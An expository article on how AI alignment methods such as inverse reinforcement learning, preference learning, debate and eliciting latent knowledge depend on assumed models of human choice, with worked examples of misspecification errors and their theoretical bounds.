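# How alignment proposals depend on their assumed model of the human overseer

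## Why alignment proposals need a model of a human

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. One way to give a system a goal is to write a reward function, which scores outcomes or actions by how good they are, and train the system to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function is easy to write for chess, where a win can score 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Nobody has a comparable formula for tidying a kitchen, let alone running a company.

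Most alignment proposals therefore rely on the behaviour, feedback or judgment of a person, called the overseer. Some have the AI infer what the overseer wants from what the overseer does. Others have the overseer compare two answers, judge an argument or use an off switch. A few aim at what people would want if they had thought about it for long enough. Every such proposal contains a human model, which is an assumption about how the overseer chooses, believes, reasons or reflects. Some proposals state this assumption as an equation, while others mention it only briefly. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay on the risks of building AI with human models, identifies five research programmes that have human modelling in their basic setup, including debate, in which a person judges arguments between AI systems.

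### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Suppose a navigation assistant is meant to learn which road a commuter named Ana prefers. She can drive to work on the motorway or the river road, and most mornings she takes the motorway. She might prefer it. She might prefer the river road but wrongly believe that the council is still digging it up. Or she might be driving out of habit, having stopped thinking about the choice years ago. Each explanation combines a goal with an account of how her goals lead to her choice of road, and all three predict that she usually takes the motorway.

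Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this observation into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The planner therefore contains all of the person's good sense, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the policy. The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. They prove it in one line by choosing the planner that outputs the observed policy for every reward function.

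The construction yields some odd models of Ana that fit every observation anyone could make of her. In one, she cares about nothing and drives on the motorway anyway. In another, she always wants to do exactly what she is doing. In a third, she hates everything she does and always picks the worst available action.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner can't rule out these silly portraits by picking the simplest explanation. If simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, the silly pairs are among the simplest there are, and a sensible pair has a counterpart of about the same length with the reward function reversed. This argument is less formal than the theorem, since program length depends on the programming language and they have to assume a reasonable one. They conclude, as Hume did in moral philosophy, that no "ought" follows from an "is"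 alone, so somebody has to put in an assumption about the planner.

Even complete data on a person's behaviour would not remove the need for a model of the human. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, imagined the easiest version of the problem he could, in which we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He still considered the problem wide open. An AI could use the table to imitate the person perfectly, but predictive accuracy alone would not let it do better than the person. For that, it would need a model of error, which Christiano calls "the main affair", because the table doesn't show which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

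The assistant still needs a model of Ana if it asks her which road she prefers, because her answer is also behaviour that it has to interpret. The answer is evidence about the roads only if she understood the question, remembers both drives and says what she thinks. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. A comparison is a choice between the two things on offer, and a demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have demonstrated. When someone switches a robot off, they choose between the robot doing nothing further and the robot doing whatever it was about to do. The second option is never shown, and in general the observer has to guess what the person was choosing from. Jeon and colleagues note that a wrong guess can spoil the inference.

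### The Boltzmann rule

Reward inference is the work of getting from a person's behaviour or feedback to a reward function. It needs a behavioural model, a human model in the form of a rule that turns a reward function into predicted behaviour. Most of the field uses the same one. If the person has a set of options and $V(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to that person, then

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta V(b)}}$$

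A Boltzmann-rational person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant, β. The higher β is, the more reliably the person picks higher-valued options. With three options worth 2, 1 and 0 and a β of 1, the person picks the best one about 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst 9%. Raising β to 5 increases the probability of picking the best option to over 99%, while at β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick any of the three.

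With only two options, A and B, the formula shrinks to

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(V(A) - V(B))}}$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model, the usual way to interpret pairwise comparisons. Only the difference in value matters. The log-odds of choosing A, meaning the logarithm of P(A) divided by P(B), are just β times that difference, so the rule is easy to run backwards: count the choices, take the log-odds, divide by β.

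There are at least two explanations for why people would behave like this. Jeon and colleagues assume that a person settles for options that are, on average, within some distance of the best. The Boltzmann rule is then the distribution that assumes the least beyond that. Economists derive the same formula from a person who never errs. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the chooser in these models always takes the best option, but the observer can't see part of what makes it best. If that hidden part varies in a particular way from choice to choice, the observer sees Boltzmann probabilities. Both explanations give the same choice frequencies, but when Ana takes the river road one Tuesday, it is a mistake under the first and, under the second, a choice she made for a reason nobody recorded.

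The rule is still standard. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, corrections and off switches, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of how developers train language models on human preferences, lists the two-option form as the basic assumption about raters. Few of its users think it describes how people actually choose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the Bradley-Terry model "deliberately minimal" and useful because it gives a simple quantity to minimise in training, and says this does not imply that human values really are a single number. That is a fair defence of a statistical tool, but it doesn't address what happens when an AI acts on the number.

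### Three ways to get 73%

Suppose the assistant has watched Ana for a long time and finds that she takes the motorway on 73% of mornings. The log-odds of 73% are about 1. The assistant assumes β = 1, so it concludes that the motorway is worth about 1 more to her than the river road. This conclusion is correct if she is Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1.

If she is more reliable than the assistant assumes, and her β is really 2, then a difference of 0.5 is enough to produce 73%, and the assistant's estimate is twice the true difference. It still correctly infers that the motorway is the better road for her. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalizes this result: the learner recovers the true reward function multiplied by the ratio of the real β to the assumed one. Observing more mornings would not reveal the mistake, because β is not identifiable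 on its own, meaning that no amount of this data would determine it. Bierlaire points out in *Derivation of the logit model*, a lecture note on the same formula, that the data determine only the product of this constant and the values, which is why analysts commonly set the constant to 1.

This kind of error is mild as long as β is wrong by the same factor everywhere. If Ana is careful about some choices and careless about others, the assistant can get the order of her preferences wrong. Suppose a hill road is worth 1 more to her than the river, but she chooses between those two carelessly, with a β of 0.5, so the assistant infers a difference of 0.5. It has already inferred that the motorway is worth 1 more than the river, when the true difference is 0.5. It therefore ranks the motorway above the hill road, although Ana prefers the hill road.

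In the last case, Ana acts partly from habit. She used to work near a motorway exit and still tends to drive that way in the morning. Suppose this habit adds 2 to her log-odds of taking the motorway, regardless of how much she values the road, and β is 1 again. If she actually prefers the river road, so that the motorway's advantage is −1, her log-odds of taking the motorway are −1 + 2 = 1, which is again a probability of 73%. The assistant infers an advantage of +1 instead of −1, so it mistakes which road she prefers and recommends the motorway as confidently as before.

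Psychologists have built choice models that represent habit separately from value. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) uses a component that strengthens a response each time a person makes it, whether or not it was rewarded. *Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration* (Brands, Knauth and colleagues, 2026) uses a running record of past choices, kept separate from the estimated rewards. An assistant with such a term in its model could in principle separate Ana's habit from her taste, for instance by watching her in a city where she has no habits yet, but only if someone has thought to include the term.

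Misspecification is a difference between the human model a method assumes and the way the human actually works. Ana's β of 2 and her habit are both examples. Misspecification differs from noise, which the Boltzmann rule already allows for. Ana takes the river road on 27% of mornings, as the rule predicts. Noise makes the estimate imprecise when data are few, but it averages out. The standard error of the observed rate falls from about 4.4 percentage points after 100 mornings to about 0.4 after 10,000. Habit causes a systematic error, which leans in a predictable direction, so more mornings of data only increase the assistant's confidence in the wrong road.

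The problem won't show up as a poor fit either, because the false account of Ana predicts her mornings exactly as well as the true one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes this situation, in which the assumed decision rule did not generate the behaviour, from the more ordinary one in which the statistical model is too crude to represent the behaviour. When the decision rule is wrong, the method still returns a definite reward function, but it may not be the person's own. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example for decisions that unfold over time, in which the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities is simply called the reward. This reward fits the data perfectly, but its predictions can fail as soon as the environment changes. If Ana moves house and leaves her habit behind, the assistant expects her to take the motorway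 73% of the time, but she takes it 27% of the time.

A systematic error can even affect everything a person reports. If β can be negative, as for a rater who reliably names the worse option, then a β of −1 with a difference of −1 also gives 73%. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes methods for ranking items from a crowd's votes that allow each rater a positive or negative β. These methods can detect a rater who votes backwards relative to the others. But the votes cannot rule out that every score and every β has the wrong sign, which is the same problem as Armstrong and Mindermann's upside-down twin, so anyone using these methods has to assume that most raters mean what they report.

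### Four jobs for a human model

In Ana's case the assistant uses the human model in reverse, inferring her goals from her behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does the same when it infers a reward function from demonstrations. So do methods that learn from a rater's comparisons, and assistance games, in which a machine works for a partner whose goals it has to discover. In all of these, a systematic error in the human model can lead the machine to infer the wrong goal, which it may then pursue very competently.

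Debate and amplification rely on a model of the human as a source of correct answers, at least for questions small enough for a person to handle. In debate, the person judges an argument between AI systems, and in amplification, the person answers a hard question with AI help on its parts. Neither proposal needs to explain why the person answers as they do.

Research on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report facts that it has worked out and people cannot see, uses the human model as a test case. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) suppose that the person reasons with a Bayes net, a graph of variables and probabilistic dependencies from which one can compute beliefs. They grant that this is too simple, but argue that a training method meant to work in the worst case should not fail in such a simple one. That people are not Bayes nets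 is therefore a weak objection here, though it would be a decisive one against a method that had to invert a Bayes net. However, passing the test is little evidence that a method would work with people whose reasoning is messier.

Proposals built on long reflection use the human model to define what counts as good. *Thoughts on Human Models* distinguishes what people want upon reflection from the procedures that stand in for it, such as their approval or what looks good to them in the time available. A long-reflection proposal aims directly at what people want upon reflection, so it has to specify who reflects, for how long and under what conditions. Nobody has done this reflecting, so there is no record of behaviour to check the specification against. If the specification is wrong, the AI can meet it exactly and still pursue the wrong goal.

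A single research programme can use its model of the human for more than one purpose. Christiano and colleagues use their Bayes net model of the human to test training methods, but they also suggest that honest answers to narrow questions may be enough to define an acceptable goal for a very powerful AI. Those answers would use a particular person's concepts, so that person would help determine the AI's goal.

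## Inferring goals from a noisily rational demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. In this setting, the overseer is a demonstrator who performs a task while a learner observes.

The demonstrator moves through an environment, which consists of states, the actions possible in each state, and the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. The learner usually knows all of this. It records which action the demonstrator took in which state. Then it takes a candidate reward function and uses a behavioural model to work out how likely a person with those goals would be to take each recorded action. Multiplying these probabilities together shows how well the candidate explains the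 whole record. Bayes' rule turns the results into degrees of belief:

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R)\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

Here $P(R)$ is the learner's belief in the reward function $R$ before watching, and $P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$ comes from the behavioural model.

Suppose Tom eats out three times, twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. The learner considers two reward functions, one in which the café is worth 2 and doughnuts are worth 1, and one with the values swapped. It gives each a 50% chance, ignores the walk and assumes that Tom is Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1. If Tom prefers the café, he picks doughnuts 27% of the time, so the three meals have a probability of 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.05. If he prefers doughnuts, the probability is about 0.14. The learner therefore ends up 73% confident that Tom prefers doughnuts. A learner whose behavioural model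 allows for temptation can draw the opposite conclusion from the same three meals, as shown below.

### Three models of the demonstrator

Most work in the field uses one of three behavioural models, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes together. All three must account for how an action now affects which rewards are available later. The long-run value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward a person can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly from then on, with later rewards counting for a little less at each step.

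In the optimal model, the demonstrator always takes an action with the highest long-run value. A single mistake makes the learner reject the demonstrator's true reward function, because the model gives mistakes a probability of zero. The model also allows many reward functions to fit the same behavior. For example, a reward function that scores everything the same makes every action optimal, so it fits any demonstrator.

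The Boltzmann-rational model applies the rule from the previous section to long-run values:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$$

This demonstrator makes mistakes, but values each action as if there would be no mistakes afterwards.

In the third model, maximum causal entropy, the demonstrator maximises the sum of rewards plus a bonus for randomness, which at each step is a constant α times the entropy of their choice. The resulting choice probabilities again have the Boltzmann form, but the action values used to compute them account for the randomness of later choices. With α set to 1, a future choice between actions worth $q_1$ and $q_2$ is worth $\log(e^{q_1} + e^{q_2})$, whereas under $Q^*$ it is worth the larger of $q_1$ and $q_2$.

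A traveller is choosing between two routes. The next step on the first route offers two actions worth 1 each, while the next step on the second offers one action worth 1 and another worth −5. A Boltzmann-rational traveller values both routes at 1 and picks each half the time. Under maximum causal entropy, the first route is worth 1.69 and the second 1.00, so the traveller takes the first route, where neither action is a mistake, 67% of the time. Skalse and Abate think this may make maximum causal entropy a plausible model of people with limited planning ability, who often prefer a direct train to a slightly faster journey with connections they could miss.

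*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that, of the three models, the Boltzmann model tolerates the most misspecification and the optimal model tolerates none. This is a reason to prefer the Boltzmann model for inferring goals, but it does not show that people choose the way the model assumes.

### Reasons to expect Boltzmann choices

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed as an axiom that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on what else is available. If Ana, the commuter from the previous section, takes the motorway three times as often as the river road, she should still do so after a hill road opens. We can give each option a weight equal to its probability divided by that of a fixed reference option. By the axiom, these weights stay the same whatever else is available, so the probability of choosing an option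 is its weight divided by the total weight of the available options. Writing each weight as $e^{\beta V}$ gives the Boltzmann rule. Reward inference needs $V$ to measure how good the option is for the person, but the axiom does not guarantee that it does.

The previous section gave another reason, the maximum-entropy argument that the rule assumes the least about someone who settles for options close to the best. A further argument starts from the cost of thinking. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take it from earlier work by Ortega and Braun. A person begins with some inclination towards each option, $p_0(a)$, and has to spend effort to move away from it. If the person chooses the probabilities $p$ that maximise

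$$\sum_a p(a)V(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

then the best they can do is $p(a) \propto p_0(a)\,e^{\beta V(a)}$. This is the Boltzmann rule if they start out indifferent. If Ana instead begins each morning with an 88% inclination towards the motorway, it adds 2 to her log-odds, which is the same as the habit that misled the navigation assistant. So the argument supports the plain rule only for people who have no such inclinations.

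The economist Gérard Debreu raised the classic objection to Luce's axiom in 1960. Suppose Ana is indifferent between the motorway and the river road and takes each half the time. The motorway then gets an identical second entrance next to the first. The axiom implies that she will now use each of the three options a third of the time, and so take the motorway two mornings out of three. A real commuter would presumably still take the river road half the time and split her motorway trips evenly between the entrances. A learner that treats the entrances as separate options would then observe 50% for the river road and 25% for each entrance, and with a β of 1 it would infer that the river road is worth about 0.69 more to her than the motorway. Near-duplicates are hard to avoid when the options are whole routes or movements, since almost every route has many variants that differ by a step or two.

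Cundy and Filan acknowledge that the rule breaks some principles of choice, but they point out that researchers have widely used it to explain how people bet and where they look in advertisements. That record supports using the rule to predict choices more strongly than it supports using the rule to infer people's values from them.

### What the demonstrator could do, knew and planned

A learner with a good model of how a person chooses between options still infers the wrong goals if it is mistaken about the situation in which the person chose. Steinhardt and Evans describe three things a learner can misunderstand: which actions the person could take, what information they had, and what long-term plans they were following.

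If a learner wrongly believes that an option was available to someone, it may conclude that the person wanted to avoid that option. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, duller packet with more peanuts. Having seen only one packet, the shopper would have bought it whatever their tastes, so the purchase is no evidence of what those tastes are. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets infers that they prefer flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

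Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four small grid worlds containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route they could consider, and a robot inferred the reward function while wrongly assuming that the person had chosen from a different set of routes. The researchers measured how much true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right set. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so most mistakes did no harm. In the worst kind, each set contained routes that the other lacked, and only the robot's set contained the best route overall. The mean loss was then 2.06, and the largest was 24.7. For the two most similar kinds of error, the mean losses were 0.23 and roughly zero.

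In one of the bad cases, the person had only two poor routes to choose from and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed the person could also have chosen other routes that were shorter and had less lava. Under that assumption, the person had picked the worst route available, so the robot inferred that they wanted long walks through lava and updated towards the opposite of the true reward function.

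Some errors about the person's options cancel out on average. Suppose the person would give the same demonstration whether choosing from their actual set of options or the set the robot assumes, and each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. Then the expected loss is zero, because swapping the sets turns every loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume too many options rather than too few, because if the person had at least two options and the robot's set includes them all, it must include something worse than the one they chose. This advice doesn't help with their peanut example, because the shopper noticed only one packet.

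People also restrict their options by planning in familiar routines. Someone crossing a city may choose between walking and taking a taxi without ever thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, and Cundy and Filan do not want a learner to conclude that this person enjoys sitting in taxis. They modelled people as making Boltzmann choices among whole routines as well as single actions. This made their predictions of people's goals much more accurate in Wikispeedia, a game of getting from one Wikipedia article to another by following links. Most other tests of such models use simulated demonstrators, so a gain with real players is stronger evidence.

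A learner can also infer the wrong goal if it is wrong about what the person knows. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café without knowing that it has closed. A learner that assumes the person knew will infer that they wanted a walk. Similarly, a learner that doesn't account for forgetting may infer that someone who keeps forgetting their passwords enjoys resetting them.

Their example of a long-term plan is a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A learner that infers roughly the right goal, but makes small errors about how the work leads to it, can easily score lower. Choosing the model with the best predictions would then select the wrong reward function. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, the first learner would predict that the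 person would ignore it and continue the boring task.

Plans are even harder to interpret when people don't stick to them. Many people would take $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, but $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of this pattern, divides a reward's value by $1 + kd$, where $d$ is the delay and $k$ is a constant. If $k$ is 1 and delays are in days, $100 today counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow as 55, but adding 30 days to both delays changes these values to 3.2 and 3.4.

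*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a learner that allows for people who are tempted to act against their own preferences. The learner distinguishes naive planners from sophisticated ones. A naive planner who prefers the vegetarian café expects to keep that preference along the way, so he takes the shortest route, passes the doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated planner foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

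Evans and colleagues gave their learner a record like Tom's, showing the routes for two visits to the doughnut shop and one to the café. On the day of the café meal, the walker had detoured around the doughnut shop. The learner put the probability that the walker preferred the café at 59%, while a version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same record, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, with a reported margin of 7 points. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement, but the people were close to evenly split. Because the walker was imaginary, the experiment could only compare the learner with human opinion, not with a known preference.

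Steinhardt and Evans simulated what happens when a learner leaves out this bias. The person it observes has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour plus random noise is very confident after six days that the person doesn't care about the task. When the person finishes it, the learner attributes all of the person's behaviour to noise and returns almost to its starting estimate. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that the person doesn't care.

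### Rational and anti-rational demonstrators

All these repairs require somebody to say which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any reward function and any policy, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function, so the mistakes can't be identified from behaviour alone. For example, a chess player might score a win as 1 and a loss as −1, search several moves ahead and play the move with the highest score. Her anti-rational twin scores a win as −1 and a loss as 1, runs the same search with every comparison reversed, and plays the move with the lowest score. The two make the same move in every position, so an observer couldn't tell them apart however many games they played. But a capable AI that adopted the twin's reward function would try to lose.

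Formally, every planner $p$ has a negative, $-p$, which treats any reward function $R$ as $p$ would treat $-R$. It follows that

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

Observing the player in more environments doesn't help, because the equation holds in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann also borrow a result on corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy an AI follows, some reward function that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half the greatest loss possible under any policy and any reward function.

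The silly accounts of a person from the previous section are among the simplest. If a planner and reward function fit a person's behaviour, running the planner on the reward function generates the person's policy, so no fitting pair can have a description much shorter than the policy's. The silly pairs are hardly longer than that. The planner that ignores its reward function needs just the policy and an instruction to output it, and the anti-rational twin is only two minus signs longer than the original.

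The further claim that a sensible account of a person is longer than the silly ones is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to the detail a sensible account would have to include, such as why thinking of an irrelevant number seems to change what someone will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people from different cultures, and even one person asked twice, give different answers about what counts as rational. This evidence makes the conjecture plausible, but the problem of the twin doesn't depend on it, because even if the sensible account were the shortest of all, its reversal would be about as short.

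The premise that behaviour is the only evidence looks most open to challenge. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a woman who calls a bet at poker. She may want to win the money and be judging her chances by her cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win and be judging his chances by how he acts. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites. Observing her brain activity could reveal whether she was attending to the cards or to him, but only to someone who already knew what that activity represented.

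People routinely infer each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions they did not learn from observation. For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the twin. It would not rule out the person who wants to do exactly what she does, since she is perfectly rational. Ruling her out also requires a limit on reward functions, such as having them score places or outcomes but not actions.

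### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a reward function could be inferred using a few such assumptions. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, taking a map and a reward function and producing a policy. They searched for the reward function that made the network's output match the demonstrator's behaviour. The demonstrators were simulated agents moving on a grid: an optimal planner, two hyperbolic discounters, a planner that saw only nearby rewards, an overconfident planner and an underconfident planner, each with and without Boltzmann noise.

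The researchers assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps and, for simplicity, that rewards attach only to squares, not to actions. Their first method also assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's reward function on 7,000 maps. The learner uses these maps to learn how the demonstrator plans, then infers the rewards on 1,000 others. The second method instead assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so the network first learns to imitate simulated optimal planners, then adjusts to the demonstrator while it infers the rewards.

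To score each method, Shah and colleagues had an optimal planner pursue the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward it collected. The average was 67% for a network trained to assume an optimal demonstrator and 80% for one trained to assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. The method with known rewards scored 90%, and the one that started near optimality scored 86%.

Without the near-optimal start, the second method collected 3%. Yet this version was better at predicting what demonstrators would do after the walls had moved. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, against 64% with the near-optimal start. This is an experimental example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since the network learned a model of the demonstrator that predicted well but contained a nearly worthless reward function.

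Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about their results because a neural network is an imprecise planner. When they replaced it with an exact planning algorithm, they recovered 98% of the reward from the optimal demonstrator, compared with 87% for the method with known rewards. They concluded that this loss of precision outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their full results are more favourable to learning. The exact planner averaged only 72% over all twelve demonstrators, since it recovered less than 9% when the demonstrator was an otherwise optimal planner with Boltzmann noise. The assumption that a person plans the same way on similar tasks may be the harder one to apply to real life because, as the researchers note, people use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

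### What mistakes reveal

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show in *Human irrationality* that an irrational demonstrator is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the learner knows how the person goes wrong. A rational commuter who values the motorway more than the river road takes it every day, whether the difference in value is 0.5 or 2. A Boltzmann-rational commuter with a β of 1 takes it 62% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so the learner can infer how strongly she prefers the motorway from how often she takes it. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems a learner can learn everything about the reward function from Boltzmann-rational behaviour and nothing from rational behaviour.

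Biases can be informative in the same way. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all of them. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if the reward function gave enough weight to speed. Watching the far-sighted driver removed less than 1% of the learner's uncertainty about the reward function, while watching the short-sighted one removed about half. In small random environments, all but one of the types of irrationality tested could, at the right strength, make inference more accurate than full rationality did.

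The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it could end up with worse beliefs than it started with. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. These results come from simulated people whose biases the researchers chose. They show that knowing someone's biases helps, but not how a learner could discover them.

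Some mistakes are temporary because the demonstrator is still learning. A person new to a film service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers, and a recommendation system has to interpret those early choices. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) mathematically analysed two models of such a person.

In the first model, the learner knows only that the person improves, meaning that the reward they lose per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. The learner can then find the person's favourite action by assuming it is the last one they took. If the person faces a single repeated choice with rewards between 0 and 1, a learner using this strategy loses at most 1 more in total than the person does. But the learner may learn nothing else. Someone who picks the same film genre every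 time may love it and dislike the rest, or may like all genres equally, and both possibilities fit the assumption that the person improves.

In the second model, the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using their current estimate of each option's value, and these estimates converge to the true values. The learner inverts the rule to infer the values from the person's choices so far. If the person's estimates improve quickly enough, the learner's average error shrinks towards zero, so it recovers the value of every option up to a constant added to all of them. The guarantee is much weaker when the person rarely picks some of the options.

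The second result assumes that the person keeps choosing worse options at a steady rate even after learning what every option is worth, and that the learner knows β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that this is an odd model of limited rationality, since someone would have to know the exact value of every option to make mistakes in the right proportions.

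## How much a slightly wrong behavioural model costs

Nobody can write down a behavioural model that matches a person exactly, so researchers want to know whether a more accurate model leads to a more accurate inferred reward function. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) finds that it does under reasonable conditions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that an arbitrarily small error in the model can still produce a very large error in the inferred reward function. The theorems are compatible because they differ, mainly in which reward functions the learner may consider and in what counts as a large error.

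### Two ways to measure the error in a model

Hong and colleagues measure the gap between the assumed model and the person with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. If the person takes action $a$ with probability $p(a)$ and the model predicts $q(a)$, the divergence is

$$\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero for a perfect prediction and grows when the person often does things to which the model gives a low probability. If Ana, the commuter, takes the motorway on 73% of mornings and the model predicts 27%, the divergence is about 0.46.

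This gives a separate number for every state and every reward function the person could have. The worst-case policy divergence is the largest of these numbers. The weighted policy divergence uses only the person's actual reward function and averages over states according to how often the person visits them. A model that badly mispredicts how people drive in snow has a large worst-case divergence, but its weighted divergence can be tiny for someone who almost never drives in snow.

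The other quantity to measure is the error in the inferred reward function. Hong and colleagues describe a reward function by parameters θ, such as the value of reaching a goal, and measure the error as the squared distance between the true parameters θ* and the inferred ones θ̃. They chose not to measure how well an AI performs with the inferred reward function, because people infer reward functions to use them in new environments, and some environments would magnify any small difference between θ* and θ̃.

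### A tiny deviation that ruins the inference

The first main theorem of Hong and colleagues shows that a small error in the behavioural model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model, any record of actions and any limit on the worst-case divergence, however small, they construct a person who diverges from the model by less than that limit, but for whom the squared error in the reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. The recorded actions are also the most likely ones for this person, so the theorem doesn't rely on the person acting out of character.

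In one illustration, a person sets a dial to a number between 0 and 1. A person with θ near 0 prefers low settings, and a person with θ near 1 prefers high ones. The learner assumes the Boltzmann rule, sees a single setting very close to 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But if this person's θ is below 0.001, they greatly overestimate the appeal of settings in a narrow window around the one the learner saw, which makes them about a billion times more likely to choose those settings. The true θ is therefore near 0, and the learner's error is about as large as it can be.

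The quirk hardly affects the person's overall behaviour if the window is narrow enough. With a window one trillionth of the dial wide, the person lands in it about 6 times in 10,000, and the divergence is about 0.01. On a continuous scale, the "most likely" action is the one with the highest probability density, and a person may still almost never take it. The example only works because the record consists of that one rare setting. A long, representative record would contain more low settings than high ones, and the learner would correct its error. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it is unlikely to arise in practice.

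### When a better model guarantees a better reward function

Their second main theorem averages over the records a person might produce, which removes this kind of bad luck. It also requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Suppose we take one action and plot the logarithm of its probability against θ. The condition holds if every such plot is a hill that bends downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some constant $c$. Then

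$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\times\text{weighted policy divergence}$$

A short argument gives this bound when data is unlimited. The learner picks the θ that gives the observed behaviour the highest average log-probability. Because this average curves downward in θ by at least $c$, its value at the true θ* is below the maximum by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance between θ* and the learner's estimate. This gap is also at most the weighted divergence, because that is how far the model at θ* falls short of perfect prediction, and no θ can do better than perfect prediction. Hong and colleagues state the curvature condition for both the person and the assumed model, but this argument needs it only for the assumed model, which a designer can inspect.

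Ana's habit illustrates the bound. Suppose the navigation assistant knows that the motorway's advantage over the river road lies between −1 and 1, and assumes a β of 1. Then $c$ is about 0.2. If the true advantage is −1 and habit adds 2 to her log-odds, the assistant infers +1. The squared error is 4, and the bound is 4.7. If the true advantage is −0.1 and habit adds only 0.2, the assistant infers +0.1. The squared error falls to 0.04 and the bound to 0.05, but the assistant still recommends the wrong road.

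The guarantee weakens quickly when preferences can be strong. If the advantage can be as large as 5, $c$ falls to about 0.007 and the factor $2/c$ rises from 10 to 300. Someone who takes the same road 99% of the time reveals little about how strongly they prefer it, so the log-likelihood is almost flat for preferences that strong.

As Hong and colleagues explain the condition informally, an action that becomes less attractive as a reward parameter θ rises should not become more attractive again as θ rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But they also found a simple violation on a grid of nine squares, where moving up is the best action when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. The plot for "up" then has two peaks, so a small change in the behaviour can move the learner's estimate from one to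 the other.

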